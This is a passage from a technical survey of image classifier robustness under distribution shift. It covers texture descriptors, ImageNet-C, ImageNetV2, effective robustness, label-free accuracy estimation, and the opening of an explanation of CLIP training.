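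When colour and direction changed together, every descriptor did badly. Four of the ten networks scored below the Fisher vector's 46.0%, while VGG-16 reached 63.6%. The paper's summary says that networks were less effective than the SIFT-based descriptors under these changes, but its averages support this only for the weaker networks.

Cusano and colleagues also tried correcting the colours before computing the descriptors. Gray-World correction assumes that the average colour of a scene is grey and rescales red, green and blue accordingly. It completely removed the effect of brightness on VGG-16 (98.4% accuracy), but under different LED colours it cut accuracy from 93.7% to 78.2%. Gray-World cancels a tint only if the light multiplies red, green and blue each by a constant, which is only approximately true with real lamps and cameras. A version of Retinex, which compares each point with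 its surroundings, worked better, raising VGG-16's accuracy from 63.6% to 69.0% when the colour and direction of the light both changed.

### Five databases of colour textures

*Hand-crafted vs learned descriptors for color texture classification* (Napoletano, 2017) extended the comparison to five databases and more kinds of change. Learned descriptors were clearly better on average. The databases differ in how far the test conditions depart from the training conditions, which affects how the results should be interpreted.

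| Database | Training and test images | Better descriptors |
|---|---|---|
| Outex 13 | Same light | Hand-crafted (colour histogram) |
| Outex 14 | One light for training, two others for testing, each with its own colour and position | Hand-crafted (LBP with local colour contrast) |
| RawFooT, the food pictures | Half of the lights for training, the rest for testing | Learned |
| KTH-TIPS2b | One sample of each material for training, three others for testing, all at several scales, poses and lights | Learned |
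| ALOT | Different patches of the same pictures, with varied camera angle, light direction and light colour | Learned |

Learned descriptors did better when scale, camera angle, light direction or light colour varied. Hand-crafted descriptors did better when the colour and position of the light changed together, and when nothing changed.

In ALOT, every test patch comes from the same picture, and so the same camera and light, as some of the training patches. A nearest-neighbour classifier can match it to those patches, so the result gives little evidence about unfamiliar camera angles. Outex 14 is stricter because its training images come from a single light. The hand-crafted descriptors may therefore have done better there because the light's colour and direction changed together, because the training set was narrow, or because of something particular to Outex.

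Most of the evidence suggests that hand-crafted descriptors won because of the Outex textures rather than the change of light. *Comparative Evaluation of Hand-Crafted Image Descriptors vs. Off-the-Shelf CNN-Based Features* (Bello-Cerezo, Bianconi and colleagues, 2019), a larger study that Napoletano co-wrote, compared 68 descriptors on 46 sets of textures. Seven sets had changing light, and hand-crafted descriptors won on only two, both from Outex. On one of these, a colour version of LBP beat the best network by 85.9% to 83.0%, but it also won on the same textures when the light did not change, by 95.3% to 90.6%. Bello-Cerezo and colleagues note, as others had before them, that LBP tends to do well on Outex. On the food pictures, where Cusano and colleagues also trained under one light and tested under another, the best network kept its lead when the colour and direction of the light changed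 together.

Neither hand-crafted descriptors nor networks were consistently better when rotation or scale changed. Hand-crafted descriptors were significantly better on three of the six sets with rotated textures, and networks were significantly better on two. Many hand-crafted descriptors give the same values for a pattern and its rotated copies, a property that is simple to write into a formula. The four sets with changes of scale were evenly split between the two approaches. A plain colour histogram did well on these sets because zooming in on an even texture hardly alters its mix of colours.

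Networks outperformed hand-crafted descriptors on all seven image sets where several conditions changed at once. On photographs that people had labelled with words such as "cracked" or "dotted", ResNet-50 scored 60.8%, while SIFT words, the best hand-crafted descriptor, scored 31.6%. The objects and materials within each class also vary in those photographs, so the gap does not reflect changes in light or scale alone.

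### The same route from dawn to dusk

A robot that builds a map as it drives has to recognize when it returns to a place. *Convolutional Neural Network-Based Image Representation for Visual Loop Closure Detection* (Hou, Zhang and Zhou, 2015) compares learned and hand-crafted descriptors for this task. The learned descriptors came from the layers of a network with AlexNet's design, trained on 2.5 million scene images. The hand-crafted ones were gist, a bag of SIFT words, the Fisher vector and VLAD. VLAD is a simpler relative of the Fisher vector that records only how local descriptors deviate from their visual words.

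For stable light, they used two standard collections of outdoor pictures, City Centre and New College, and concluded that both kinds of descriptor performed similarly. Their curves are close on City Centre but not on New College, where VLAD reached an average precision of 93.9% and the Fisher vector 93.1%, compared with 82.4% for the best network layer, the last pooling layer.

To test the effect of changing light, Hou and colleagues drove a robot along the same 650-metre campus route at 06:20, 10:05, 14:10, 16:40 and 22:15, and matched the later pictures to those from dawn. The hand-crafted descriptors were very sensitive to the change. SIFT had likewise lost most true matches between day and night photographs of landmarks. The network's convolutional and pooling layers were little affected. Its fully connected layers did considerably worse, but the best of them still beat gist and SIFT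 words.

It rained during the afternoon run at 14:10, so the runs differed in slightly more than light. The descriptors also differ in whether they preserve position. A robot on a fixed route sees buildings in roughly the same part of the image each time, and the pooling layers retain that layout while the SIFT-based descriptors discard it. Position can't be the whole explanation, since gist also preserves layout and still did poorly.

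### ImageNet-C

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) made this kind of test a standard benchmark. ImageNet-C applies 15 synthetic corruptions to ImageNet's validation images, each at five strengths. The corruptions are three kinds of noise, four kinds of blur, four effects of weather and light (snow, frost, fog and brightness), and four digital changes such as JPEG compression. Networks being tested are not supposed to train on these corruptions.

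Some corruptions are harder than others, so the benchmark divides a network's errors by AlexNet's. For each corruption,

corruption error = (sum of the network's error rates at the five strengths) / (sum of AlexNet's error rates at the same strengths).

The average over the 15 corruptions is the mean corruption error, or mCE. AlexNet has 100% by definition, and lower is better.

A network can lower its mCE just by being more accurate on clean pictures. Suppose its error rises from 24% on clean pictures to 60% in fog, while AlexNet's rises from 44% to 80%. Its corruption error is 60 / 80 = 75%, even though fog added 36 points to both networks' errors. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore also report a relative version, which subtracts the clean error first and here gives 36 / 36 = 100%. In their results, ResNet-50 had an mCE of 76.7% but a relative mCE of about 105%, so its errors grew slightly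 more than AlexNet's did.

### Training on one noise and testing on another

If noise harms a network, the obvious remedy is to add noise to its training pictures. *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) examined how far this helps by training copies of ResNet-50 on pictures from 16 broad classes, each copy with a different distortion, and comparing them with people.

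The networks beat the people when training and test pictures had the same distortion. But a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise performed at chance (6.25% with 16 classes) on uniform noise, even though the two look much alike to a person. Salt-and-pepper noise turns random pixels black or white, and uniform noise adds a random amount to every pixel.

Later work has qualified this result. In *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) found that training with Gaussian noise improved results on many other corruptions in ImageNet-C, provided they tuned the noise's strength. In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) tested 52 networks on 17 sets of altered pictures. The best networks now matched or exceeded people on most of the sets, and the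 most successful had usually trained on far more pictures than ImageNet contains.

### What a formula guarantees and what training covers

The earlier three-pixel calculation for SIFT proves that added brightness cancels in every picture, whether it shows a cow or a lung, so the result needs no separate test on lungs. The proof does not cover a light that moves from left to right, and testing more pictures would not extend it to that case.

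Training offers no such proof, because it only lowers the average error on the pictures and alterations it uses. Suppose one unit in a network outputs the amount by which a pixel exceeds 200, and zero otherwise. Engineers brighten the training pictures by up to 20, but even then no pixel passes 200, so the unit always outputs zero and the network appears unaffected by brightness. In a new photograph, the same brightening raises a pixel from 195 to 215, and the unit's output rises from 0 to 15. Salt-and-pepper noise and uniform noise may differ in a similar way, since each pushes a network's units into a range that the other seldom reaches.

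Training can make a descriptor tolerate changes for which nobody has a formula. For example, how shading changes when a lamp moves depends on the surface's relief, which a single picture doesn't fully show. VGG-16 presumably learned to tolerate changes in light direction from ImageNet, whose photographs show objects of the same class lit from many sides.

A designed invariance also discards information that can be useful. With the light unchanged, LBP classified 80.4% of the food squares correctly on grey pictures and 93.6% on colour pictures. Under different LED colours, it did better on grey pictures, with 70.8% correct against 48.4% on colour pictures.

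The two approaches can work together, as Retinex and VGG-16 did. Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026) give a more recent example in *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*. They trained ResNet-50 on images of tissue samples, textiles and types of ground, where the class depends on fine patterns. The networks relied mainly on gradual changes in brightness across the image, such as shading, although the fine patterns were more informative. The mildest fog in ImageNet-C, which alters these gradual changes, cut accuracy by as much as 70%. Mild blur, which removes fine detail, had little effect.

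Şirin and colleagues then filtered the slowest changes out of all training and test pictures and retrained the networks. Accuracy rose by up to 10% on ordinary test pictures and by up to 40% in fog. Some of the gain in fog probably comes from the filter removing part of the fog itself, rather than from the networks learning better features. On blurred pictures the filter sometimes helped and sometimes hurt, because the networks now depended on the detail that blur destroys.

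### Shape against surface texture

A photograph of a cat contains both a cat's outline and fur texture, so a correct answer doesn't show which of them a network used. Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2019) separated the two in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* with style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface texture of another. This produced pictures such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. People and networks then chose one of 16 classes for each picture.

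Their measure, shape bias, is the share of answers that match the shape, among those that match either the shape or the texture. If a network answers "cat" (the shape) for 20 such pictures, "elephant" (the texture) for 60 and something else for 20, its shape bias is 20 / 80 = 25%. People scored 95.9%, AlexNet 42.9%, ResNet-50 22.1% and VGG-16 17.2%. VGG-16's low score fits the food experiment, in which it did well on pictures containing only texture.

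Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues next repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that surface texture no longer indicated the class. ResNet-50 trained on these pictures had a shape bias of 81%. The architecture can evidently use shape, but ordinary ImageNet training does little to make it do so. Training on original and repainted pictures together also lowered the mCE on ImageNet-C from 76.7% to 69.3%.

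They attributed the greater robustness to the use of shape, but Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021) disputed this in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?* They trained networks on different mixtures of natural pictures, edge drawings and repainted pictures, and found no clear correlation between shape bias and robustness. Networks became robust when the training pictures varied in style, and the higher shape bias appeared to be a by-product. Their account is more convincing because their experiments varied style and shape bias separately.

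Newer networks have a shape bias much closer to that of people. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (Dehghani, Djolonga and colleagues, 2023) reports 87% for its largest model.

The original diagnosis is also in doubt. When shape and texture conflict, the test shows which one a network follows, but the network may still depend heavily on the other. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) instead measured how much accuracy fell when shape, texture or colour was suppressed one at a time. By this test, convolutional networks depended mostly on local shape, meaning small pieces of outline. The two findings are compatible if repainting a cat with elephant skin disrupts these small pieces and leaves only the overall silhouette intact.

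### Six foundation models under nine edits

Vision foundation models are networks trained on very large collections of data and reused for many tasks, often with their weights frozen. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, tested four versions of CLIP and two of DINOv2 on nine image edits similar to those in ImageNet-C, each at five evenly spaced settings.

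They first measured how far an edit moves the descriptor, which these networks scale to length 1. One measure is (1 − cosine) / 2, calculated for the two versions of a picture whose descriptors point in the most different directions. This equals the square of half the distance between those two descriptors. Their preferred measure, DivergenceRadius, is the radius of the smallest ball that contains the descriptors of all versions of the picture.

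The two measures differ when descriptors spread in several directions. Three vectors at 120 degrees to one another are spread as evenly around a circle as possible, so they should get the maximum score of 1. The ball has radius 1, but the cosine measure gives (1 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.75. Liu and colleagues prefer the ball for this reason, although no edit in their tests produced a spread close to this. The two measures tracked the loss of accuracy about equally well, with correlations between 0.89 and 0.94 across the nine edits.

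On ImageNet, the average radius under JPEG compression was 0.038 for the large version of DINOv2 and 0.084 for the CLIP network of the same size. When the picture was out of focus, the radius was larger for DINOv2 (0.146) than for CLIP (0.108). A radius of 0.146 corresponds to two descriptors about 17 degrees apart. An edit does harm only if it moves a picture's descriptor towards those of another class, so the radius alone can't establish Liu and colleagues' claim that the models are generally non-robust.

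The loss of accuracy is easier to interpret. CLIP was tested without training a classifier, by choosing the class name whose text vector was closest to the picture's vector, and DINOv2 was tested with a linear probe. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy were lost to each edit, and its headings give the accuracy on unaltered pictures. Food101 contains photographs of 101 kinds of dish.

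| Edit | CLIP, ImageNet (68.4%) | DINOv2, ImageNet (86.6%) | CLIP, Food101 (92.0%) | DINOv2, Food101 (94.1%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast | 1.1 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 2.3 |
| Brightness | 2.1 | 0.9 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| Fog | 2.4 | 0.5 | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| Gaussian noise | 2.4 | 0.9 | 5.4 | 4.4 |
| JPEG compression | 3.3 | 2.0 | 4.6 | 2.9 |
| Elastic distortion | 4.9 | 1.6 | 4.8 | 4.5 |
| Frost | 7.0 | 3.0 | 12.7 | 9.1 |
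| Out of focus | 8.3 | 4.4 | 10.3 | 7.1 |
| Frosted glass | 9.4 | 3.7 | 9.1 | 6.8 |

These losses are small compared with those of earlier networks. DINOv2 lost less than one point on ImageNet under changes in contrast and brightness, which SIFT was designed to cancel. On Food101 it lost 2.3 points for contrast and 3.3 for brightness, so its tolerance depends on the classes as well as the type of change. CLIP lost more than DINOv2 in most cases, but the results are not strictly comparable because only one of the two had a trained classifier.

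In the CLIP family, the larger models' features generally changed more under the edits than the smaller models' did, while in the DINOv2 family the largest model's features changed less. Features from CLIP's vision transformers changed less under every edit than those from its convolutional networks of similar size.

As a repair, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a CLIP network on 20,000 unlabelled ImageNet pictures. Writing f for the original network and f′ for the new one, training minimises the average of

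−cos(f′(picture), f′(edited picture)) − λ × cos(f(picture), f′(picture)).

The first term pulls the descriptors of a picture and its edited copy together, and the second keeps the new descriptor close to the old one. The second term is needed because a network can satisfy the first perfectly by giving every picture the same vector. Without the second term (λ = 0), the radius shrank to 0.01 and accuracy fell to 0.16%, barely above chance for 1,000 classes. At λ = 1, the radius fell from 0.084 to 0.06 and accuracy on unaltered pictures stayed at 68.0%.

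Liu and colleagues report these results for JPEG compression, but they measured accuracy after the repair only on unaltered pictures, so the repaired network's accuracy on compressed pictures is still unknown. The experiments with salt-and-pepper and uniform noise are a reason to test the repair on other edits too, especially blur, which lowered CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet more than twice as much as compression did.

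## ImageNet collected a second time, and predicting the loss without labels

Researchers who blur a picture or add fog know what they have changed, but newly collected photographs can differ from old ones in many ways that nobody notices. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) measured how much accuracy classifiers lose on new photographs that are meant to be just like the old ones. They repeated the collection of ImageNet's validation set, which most papers use for testing, and CIFAR-10's test set as exactly as they could. CIFAR-10 is a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes such as frog and truck.

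### The second collection

Recht and colleagues built ImageNetV2, a new ImageNet test set of 10,000 pictures, from 208,145 candidates they downloaded from Flickr. Crowd workers looked at grids of 48 pictures and selected those that showed a given class. The share of workers who select a picture is its selection frequency. The grids also contained pictures from the original test set, so the team could measure the distribution of selection frequencies in each original class. They drew ten new pictures per class with roughly the same distribution and reviewed them all by hand. For CIFAR-10, they picked about 2,000 new pictures from the same source as the originals.

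The table shows accuracy in percent. The Fisher vectors combine SIFT with simple colour statistics. "Random features" are the outputs of a one-layer network whose filters are randomly chosen image patches instead of trained weights.

| Test set | Classifier | Old pictures | New pictures | Absolute gap (points) | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Best network | 98.4 | 95.5 | 2.9 | 3% |
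| CIFAR-10 | ResNet, 110 layers | 93.5 | 85.2 | 8.3 | 9% |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features, best version | 85.6 | 73.1 | 12.5 | 15% |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features, worst version | 83.3 | 67.9 | 15.4 | 18% |
| ImageNet | Best network | 82.9 | 72.2 | 10.7 | 13% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 76.1 | 63.3 | 12.8 | 17% |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 12.5 | 22% |
| ImageNet | Fisher vector, 256 Gaussians | 35.1 | 24.1 | 11.0 | 31% |
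| ImageNet | Fisher vector, 16 Gaussians | 21.2 | 15.0 | 6.2 | 29% |

Every classifier lost accuracy on the new pictures, but the ranking of the networks hardly changed. Each additional percentage point of accuracy on the old test pictures came with about 1.1 points on the new ones for ImageNet and 1.7 for CIFAR-10. If years of tuning on the old pictures had specialised the networks to them, the newest networks should have gained little on the new ones. Recht and colleagues conclude that the new pictures are slightly harder, although they can't exclude a form of specialisation that lowers every network's accuracy by about the same amount.

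The two CIFAR-10 test sets are very hard to tell apart. A network trained to distinguish old test pictures from new ones was right at most 53.1% of the time, though it had only 3,200 pictures to learn from. By Ben-David and colleagues' formula, half the divergence between the sets is then about 0.06, or 6 percentage points, which is less than the 8.3 points that the 110-layer ResNet lost. This doesn't contradict their theorem, because its bound also includes λ. Nine graduate students, tested on the pictures that were hardest for networks, did about equally well on old and new ones.

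### Fisher vectors and networks on one line

The absolute gap makes the smallest Fisher vector look like the most robust classifier on ImageNet, while the relative drop makes it look almost the least robust. A better comparison is with the trend across all classifiers. For the ImageNet networks, Recht and colleagues found

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2.

This formula gives 18.8% for the largest Fisher vector, which scored 24.1%, and 3.3% for the smallest, which scored 15.0%. Fisher vectors therefore seem more robust than the trend predicts, but a straight line in percentages can't hold at low accuracies. It would give a classifier that scored 15% on the old pictures a negative accuracy on the new ones.

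Recht and colleagues got a better fit on a probit scale, which converts each accuracy into a number of standard deviations of a normal distribution. On this scale 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. One straight line describes both the networks and the Fisher vectors. The fit doesn't depend on including the Fisher vectors. A probit line through only AlexNet and the best network predicts accuracies of 25.3%, 19.9% and 14.5% for the three Fisher vectors tested, and their measured accuracies were 24.1%, 19.2% and 15.0%.

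The random features also follow the trend on CIFAR-10. The straight line, new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7, comes within 1.2 points of all four versions, although Recht and colleagues included those versions when fitting it.

On these two shifts, classifiers without trained features lost about as much accuracy as their results on the old pictures would suggest. However, Recht and colleagues' Fisher vector implementation scored 17 points below the published 2012 result when allowed five guesses per picture, so a stronger one might not fit this pattern.

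Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how such a line could arise. In it, each picture has a difficulty, each classifier has a skill, and the chance of a correct answer depends on the difference. If the new pictures are harder by a fixed amount on average, every classifier's probit score falls by the same amount. A fall of 0.3 lowers one classifier's accuracy from 97.7% to 95.5% and another's from 50% to 38.2%. A weaker classifier can therefore lose many more percentage points without handling the change any worse.

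### Noisy votes in the replication

Much of the loss on ImageNetV2 may come from how Recht and colleagues matched selection frequencies. The networks scored 11.8 points lower on ImageNetV2 than on the original test set, but 2.1 points higher on another version that the team built from the pictures workers selected most often. The labels in both versions were correct, so accuracy depends heavily on how clear-cut the pictures are.

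Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, showed that the matching had made the new pictures harder than intended. Only about ten workers had judged each picture, so the measured frequencies were noisy, and pictures with the same measured frequency could have different true frequencies on average in the two collections.

Suppose workers select an easy picture 95% of the time and a hard one 70% of the time. An easy picture gets exactly nine votes out of ten with probability 0.315, and a hard one with probability 0.121. If 80% of ImageNet's pictures are easy, then 91% of its pictures with nine votes are easy. If 20% of the Flickr candidates are easy, then 39% of the candidates with nine votes are easy. Matching pictures by vote count therefore replaces many easy pictures with hard ones that received nine votes by chance.

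Engstrom and colleagues had 40 workers judge each picture again. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original pictures and 80.7% for ImageNetV2, whereas Recht and colleagues had measured 71% and 73%. Recht and colleagues' raw data also suggest that noise in the matching contributed to the accuracy gap. Repeating the matching with five votes per picture instead of ten, which adds noise, widened the gap from 12 to 14 points.

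Reweighting ImageNetV2 to match the new frequencies explains about half of the average loss, reducing it from 11.7 to 5.7 points. Frequencies estimated from forty votes are still noisy, and two statistical corrections for this noise gave losses of 4.6 and 3.6 points. Engstrom and colleagues report the second figure as 3.6 ± 1.5, and it depends on assuming particular shapes for the distributions of true frequencies.

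People who use a classifier will see more errors on harder pictures, whatever the reason those pictures were selected. The correction affects how to interpret the errors, because a drop of 11.7 points no longer implies that networks fail on new pictures of the same difficulty.

### Effective robustness

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, turned the trend into a measure. They fit a curve β to the results of ordinary ImageNet networks, so that β(x) is the usual target accuracy of a network with source accuracy x. The effective robustness of a network f is

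ρ(f) = target accuracy of f − β(source accuracy of f).

For example, suppose network P falls from 80% on ImageNet to 70% on ImageNetV2, and network Q falls from 70% to 60%. Both lose 10 points. The straight line above gives 1.11 × 80 − 20.2 = 68.6% for P and 57.5% for Q. The effective robustness of P is therefore 1.4 points and that of Q is 2.5 points. (Taori and colleagues fit their line on a logit scale, which resembles the probit scale.)

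A high ρ alone doesn't make a network useful, as Q's lower target accuracy shows. Taori and colleagues found an extreme case among networks trained to withstand tiny worst-case changes to their input. On neighbouring video frames, these networks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but the ResNet-50 versions were on average 8.5 points less accurate on the hardest frames than an ordinarily trained ResNet-50.

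The study tested 204 ImageNet networks on seven natural shifts, which use new photographs or video frames rather than edited pictures. Most methods designed to improve robustness gave little or no effective robustness on these shifts. Better results on edits like those in ImageNet-C hardly carried over, and the correlation between effective robustness on such edits and on ImageNetV2 was only 0.24.

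Training on much larger collections slightly improved effective robustness in several cases. On ImageNetV2 and similar collections, a network trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes gained 2.1 points, and networks trained on a billion Instagram pictures gained 1.5. Another network, trained on 300 million pictures, scored −0.23. Training on only part of ImageNet lowered accuracy but left effective robustness unchanged, so the number of pictures evidently does not explain the gains by itself.

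On one test set, which contained only pictures that a ResNet-50 had misclassified, the plot of test accuracy against ImageNet accuracy bent sharply instead of following a straight line. Networks less accurate than ResNet-50 on ImageNet scored close to chance on the test set. For more accurate networks, each additional point on ImageNet brought at least 8 points on the test set. A trend can therefore reflect how people chose the test pictures.

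### Where the line holds and where it breaks

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, tested the trend with more than 3,000 trained models. They found that nearest neighbours, random forests and other older classifiers often followed the same line as networks. The table gives R², which is 1 if all models lie exactly on a probit line and 0 if source accuracy does not help predict target accuracy.

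| Source | Target | R² |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same classes in pictures from ImageNet | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with artificial fog | 0.990 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras | Cameras in other places, networks first trained on ImageNet | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras | Cameras in other places, models trained from scratch | 0.536 |
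| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with Gaussian noise | 0.44 |

The trend did not hold at all on tissue slides from a hospital that had supplied no training images. Models with 95% source accuracy scored anywhere from about 50%, the accuracy of random guessing, to 95% there. Stronger data augmentation reduced this spread but didn't remove it.

Miller and colleagues explain the failure on Gaussian noise by the fact that noise affects some features more than others. Suppose classifier A uses a feature that averages 10 for one class and −10 for the other, with a standard deviation of 10 within each class. Classifier B uses a feature that averages 1 and −1, with a standard deviation of 1. Both are right for 84% of source images, because each class average lies one standard deviation from the boundary. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 3 to each feature raises A's standard deviation to √109, or 10.4,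 and B's to √10, or 3.2. A is still right for 83% of images, but B for only 62%.

Noise proportional to each number's spread would harm A and B equally. Miller and colleagues tested this by giving the noise the same covariance as CIFAR-10's images, and R² rose from 0.44 to 0.93. This supports their explanation in the case of noise, but they don't have a general rule for which real shifts will produce a line.

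Pretraining on other images can also move a network off the line. When Miller and colleagues fine-tuned ImageNet networks, the networks stayed on the line for CIFAR-10 and the satellite images but formed a separate line for the wildlife cameras. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) notes that CLIP lies well above the trend of ImageNet networks.

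The slope can even be negative, meaning that models with higher source accuracy do worse on the target, and choosing the model with the best source accuracy would be a mistake. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) found in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy data combined with nuisance features, which carry no real information about the class, can be enough to cause this.

### Predicting accuracy from agreement

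Drawing an accuracy line requires labelled target images, and anyone who has those can measure the loss directly. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) proposes replacing accuracy with agreement, the share of images to which two networks give the same label.

1. Train several networks on the source, and measure each one's accuracy on held-out source images.
2. For each pair of networks, measure agreement on source images and on unlabelled target images.
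3. Plot target agreement against source agreement on a probit scale, and fit a line.
4. Use the same line to convert each network's source accuracy into a predicted target accuracy.

Suppose one pair of networks agrees on 93.3% of source images and 84.1% of target images, and another pair on 84.1% and 69.1%. In probit units, agreement falls from 1.5 to 1 for the first pair and from 1 to 0.5 for the second, so the line through these points subtracts 0.5. A network with 97.7% source accuracy has a probit score of 2, so its predicted target score is 1.5, or 93.3% accuracy.

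Step 4 relies on an observation rather than a theorem. *Agreement-on-the-Line* reports that, on many shifts, the agreement line and the accuracy line of neural networks had nearly the same slope and intercept. Because this evidence comes from neural networks, it doesn't justify using the method for Fisher vectors, even if their accuracies lie on the networks' accuracy line.

Users can check the method without labels by seeing whether the agreement points form a line. If the points are scattered, there is little reason to trust the prediction. But networks can also agree on the same mistake. If every network recognises cows by the grass around them, they will all label horses in a meadow "cow", giving 100% agreement and zero accuracy on those pictures.

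### Predicting accuracy from confidence

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) introduced average thresholded confidence (ATC), which works with a single classifier. ATC uses the classifier's confidence, for example the probability it gives to its chosen class. The table shows an invented example with ten labelled source images and ten unlabelled target images, each set sorted by confidence.

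| Image | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source confidence | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Correct? | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Target confidence | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.45 |

1. The classifier is right for eight of the ten source images, so its source accuracy is 80%.
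2. The program chooses a threshold that leaves 80% of the source images above it. Any value between 0.60 and 0.70 works, for example 0.65.
3. Six of the ten target images have a confidence above 0.65, so the predicted target accuracy is 60%.

Source image 6 is above the threshold but wrong, and image 10 is below it but right, so the threshold doesn't perfectly separate right answers from wrong ones. ATC only requires these two kinds of exception to be equally common on the target, as they are on the source.

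Two simpler methods give different predictions here. The first takes the average confidence on the target images, 72.6%, as the predicted accuracy. The second subtracts the 9.7-point drop in average confidence (from 82.3% to 72.6%) from the source accuracy, which gives 70.3%.

Garg and colleagues report that ATC's estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods under shifts that included artificial corruptions, repeated collections and new subpopulations. *ALSA* (2025), which proposes a competing method, compares errors on Recht and colleagues' new CIFAR-10 pictures. Accuracy estimates based on average confidence were off by a mean of 4.82 points, those based on the fall in confidence by 4.69, and ATC's by 1.27. Estimates from the better of *ALSA*'s two versions were off by 1.22.

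An error of 1.27 points is about as small as this test can show, since accuracy measured on 2,000 pictures is uncertain by roughly a point. But the shift is mild, and accuracy on it follows a nearly perfect line. The result is therefore little evidence of how accurate such predictions would be after a change like the one from tobacco documents to newer pages, where AlexNet's confidence became much less useful for separating pages that belonged to its categories from pages that didn't.

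Lin, Haghighat and colleagues (2025) note in *Intra-Class Probabilistic Embeddings for Uncertainty Estimation in Vision-Language Models* that more recent classifiers such as CLIP and SigLIP can be overconfident too, often giving high scores to wrong answers. Their method fits a Gaussian distribution to each class's image features and lowers the confidence score for images that look atypical of their predicted class. It flagged individual errors better than existing methods on five datasets, but it requires labelled training images whose features resemble those of the test images. Under a large shift, correctly classified images may look atypical as well.

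### Why no method works for every shift

Every label-free method predicts target accuracy from labelled source images, unlabelled target images and one or more classifiers. If two possible targets contain the same images with different labels, it must make the same prediction for both, even if the true accuracies differ.

In the earlier example of dogs and cats, a classifier that labels dark pictures "dog" and light ones "cat" correctly labels 80% of each species in the source. The share of dark pictures rises from 50% in the source to 65% in the target.

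- If three quarters of the target animals are dogs and the light is unchanged, the classifier is still right for 80% of both species, so its accuracy is 80%.
- If half are dogs but more people photographed their cats in the evening, 80% of dog pictures and 50% of cat pictures may be dark. That also makes 65% of all pictures dark, but accuracy is now (80% + 50%) / 2 = 65%.

This classifier cannot distinguish the two targets. A prediction of 72.5% would be off by 7.5 points for both, and any other prediction would be further off for one of them.

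The argument applies to any descriptor, even a richer one that might distinguish these two cases. For any set of unlabelled target images, the true labels could in principle all match the classifier's answers, giving 100% accuracy, or all contradict them, giving 0%. A method can estimate accuracy without labels only by assuming that some labellings won't occur. ATC assumes that the link between confidence and accuracy carries over in a particular way, and agreement-on-the-line assumes that the two lines coincide.

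*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for a related task, building lists of labels (prediction sets) that contain the right label with a chosen probability for every class separately. A method without target labels may be justified if somebody has verified what kind of shift occurred. If images and labels can change together without restriction, unlabelled images show how the features have moved but can't guarantee that probability, so the user needs labelled target images.

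*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) points out that existing accuracy estimates use evidence only from the model under test, and that they become less reliable under shift because the model's predictions become biased. The paper adds a foundation model as a second source of evidence. This could expose the error with cows and grass if the foundation model doesn't make the same error. The method still needs an assumption, because the foundation model also receives only the images.

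Labelling a random sample of target images avoids these assumptions. If the true accuracy is 80%, a sample of 100 images will measure it to within about 8 points 95% of the time, and a sample of 400 to within about 4. The sample has to come from the images the classifier will receive, and the user has to draw a new sample when those images change.

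## Features trained on images from the web

Most of the methods that Taori and colleagues tested gave ImageNet networks little or no effective robustness, meaning accuracy on the target data above what their ImageNet accuracy predicts. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, was the first clear exception. OpenAI trained it on 400 million captioned images from the web instead of ImageNet's labelled photographs. Researchers have since tried to find out whether such networks are better at handling images unlike their training data, or whether their training data cover more kinds of image.

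### How CLIP learns from captions

CLIP has an image network, which turns a picture into a vector, and a text network, which turns a caption into a vector of the same length. Each training step uses a batch of pictures with their captions.

1. The networks compute a vector for every picture and every caption, and the program scales each vector to length 1.
2. The program computes the cosine between every picture and every caption. With N pairs, this gives an N by N table with the matching pairs on the diagonal, much like the table of distances that HardNet uses for patches.
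3. It multiplies the cosines by a scale factor and converts each row into probabilities. The row for a picture then contains the probability that each caption belongs to it. The program does the same with the columns, to find the right picture for each caption.
4. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability of the correct match. Training changes both networks to lower it.

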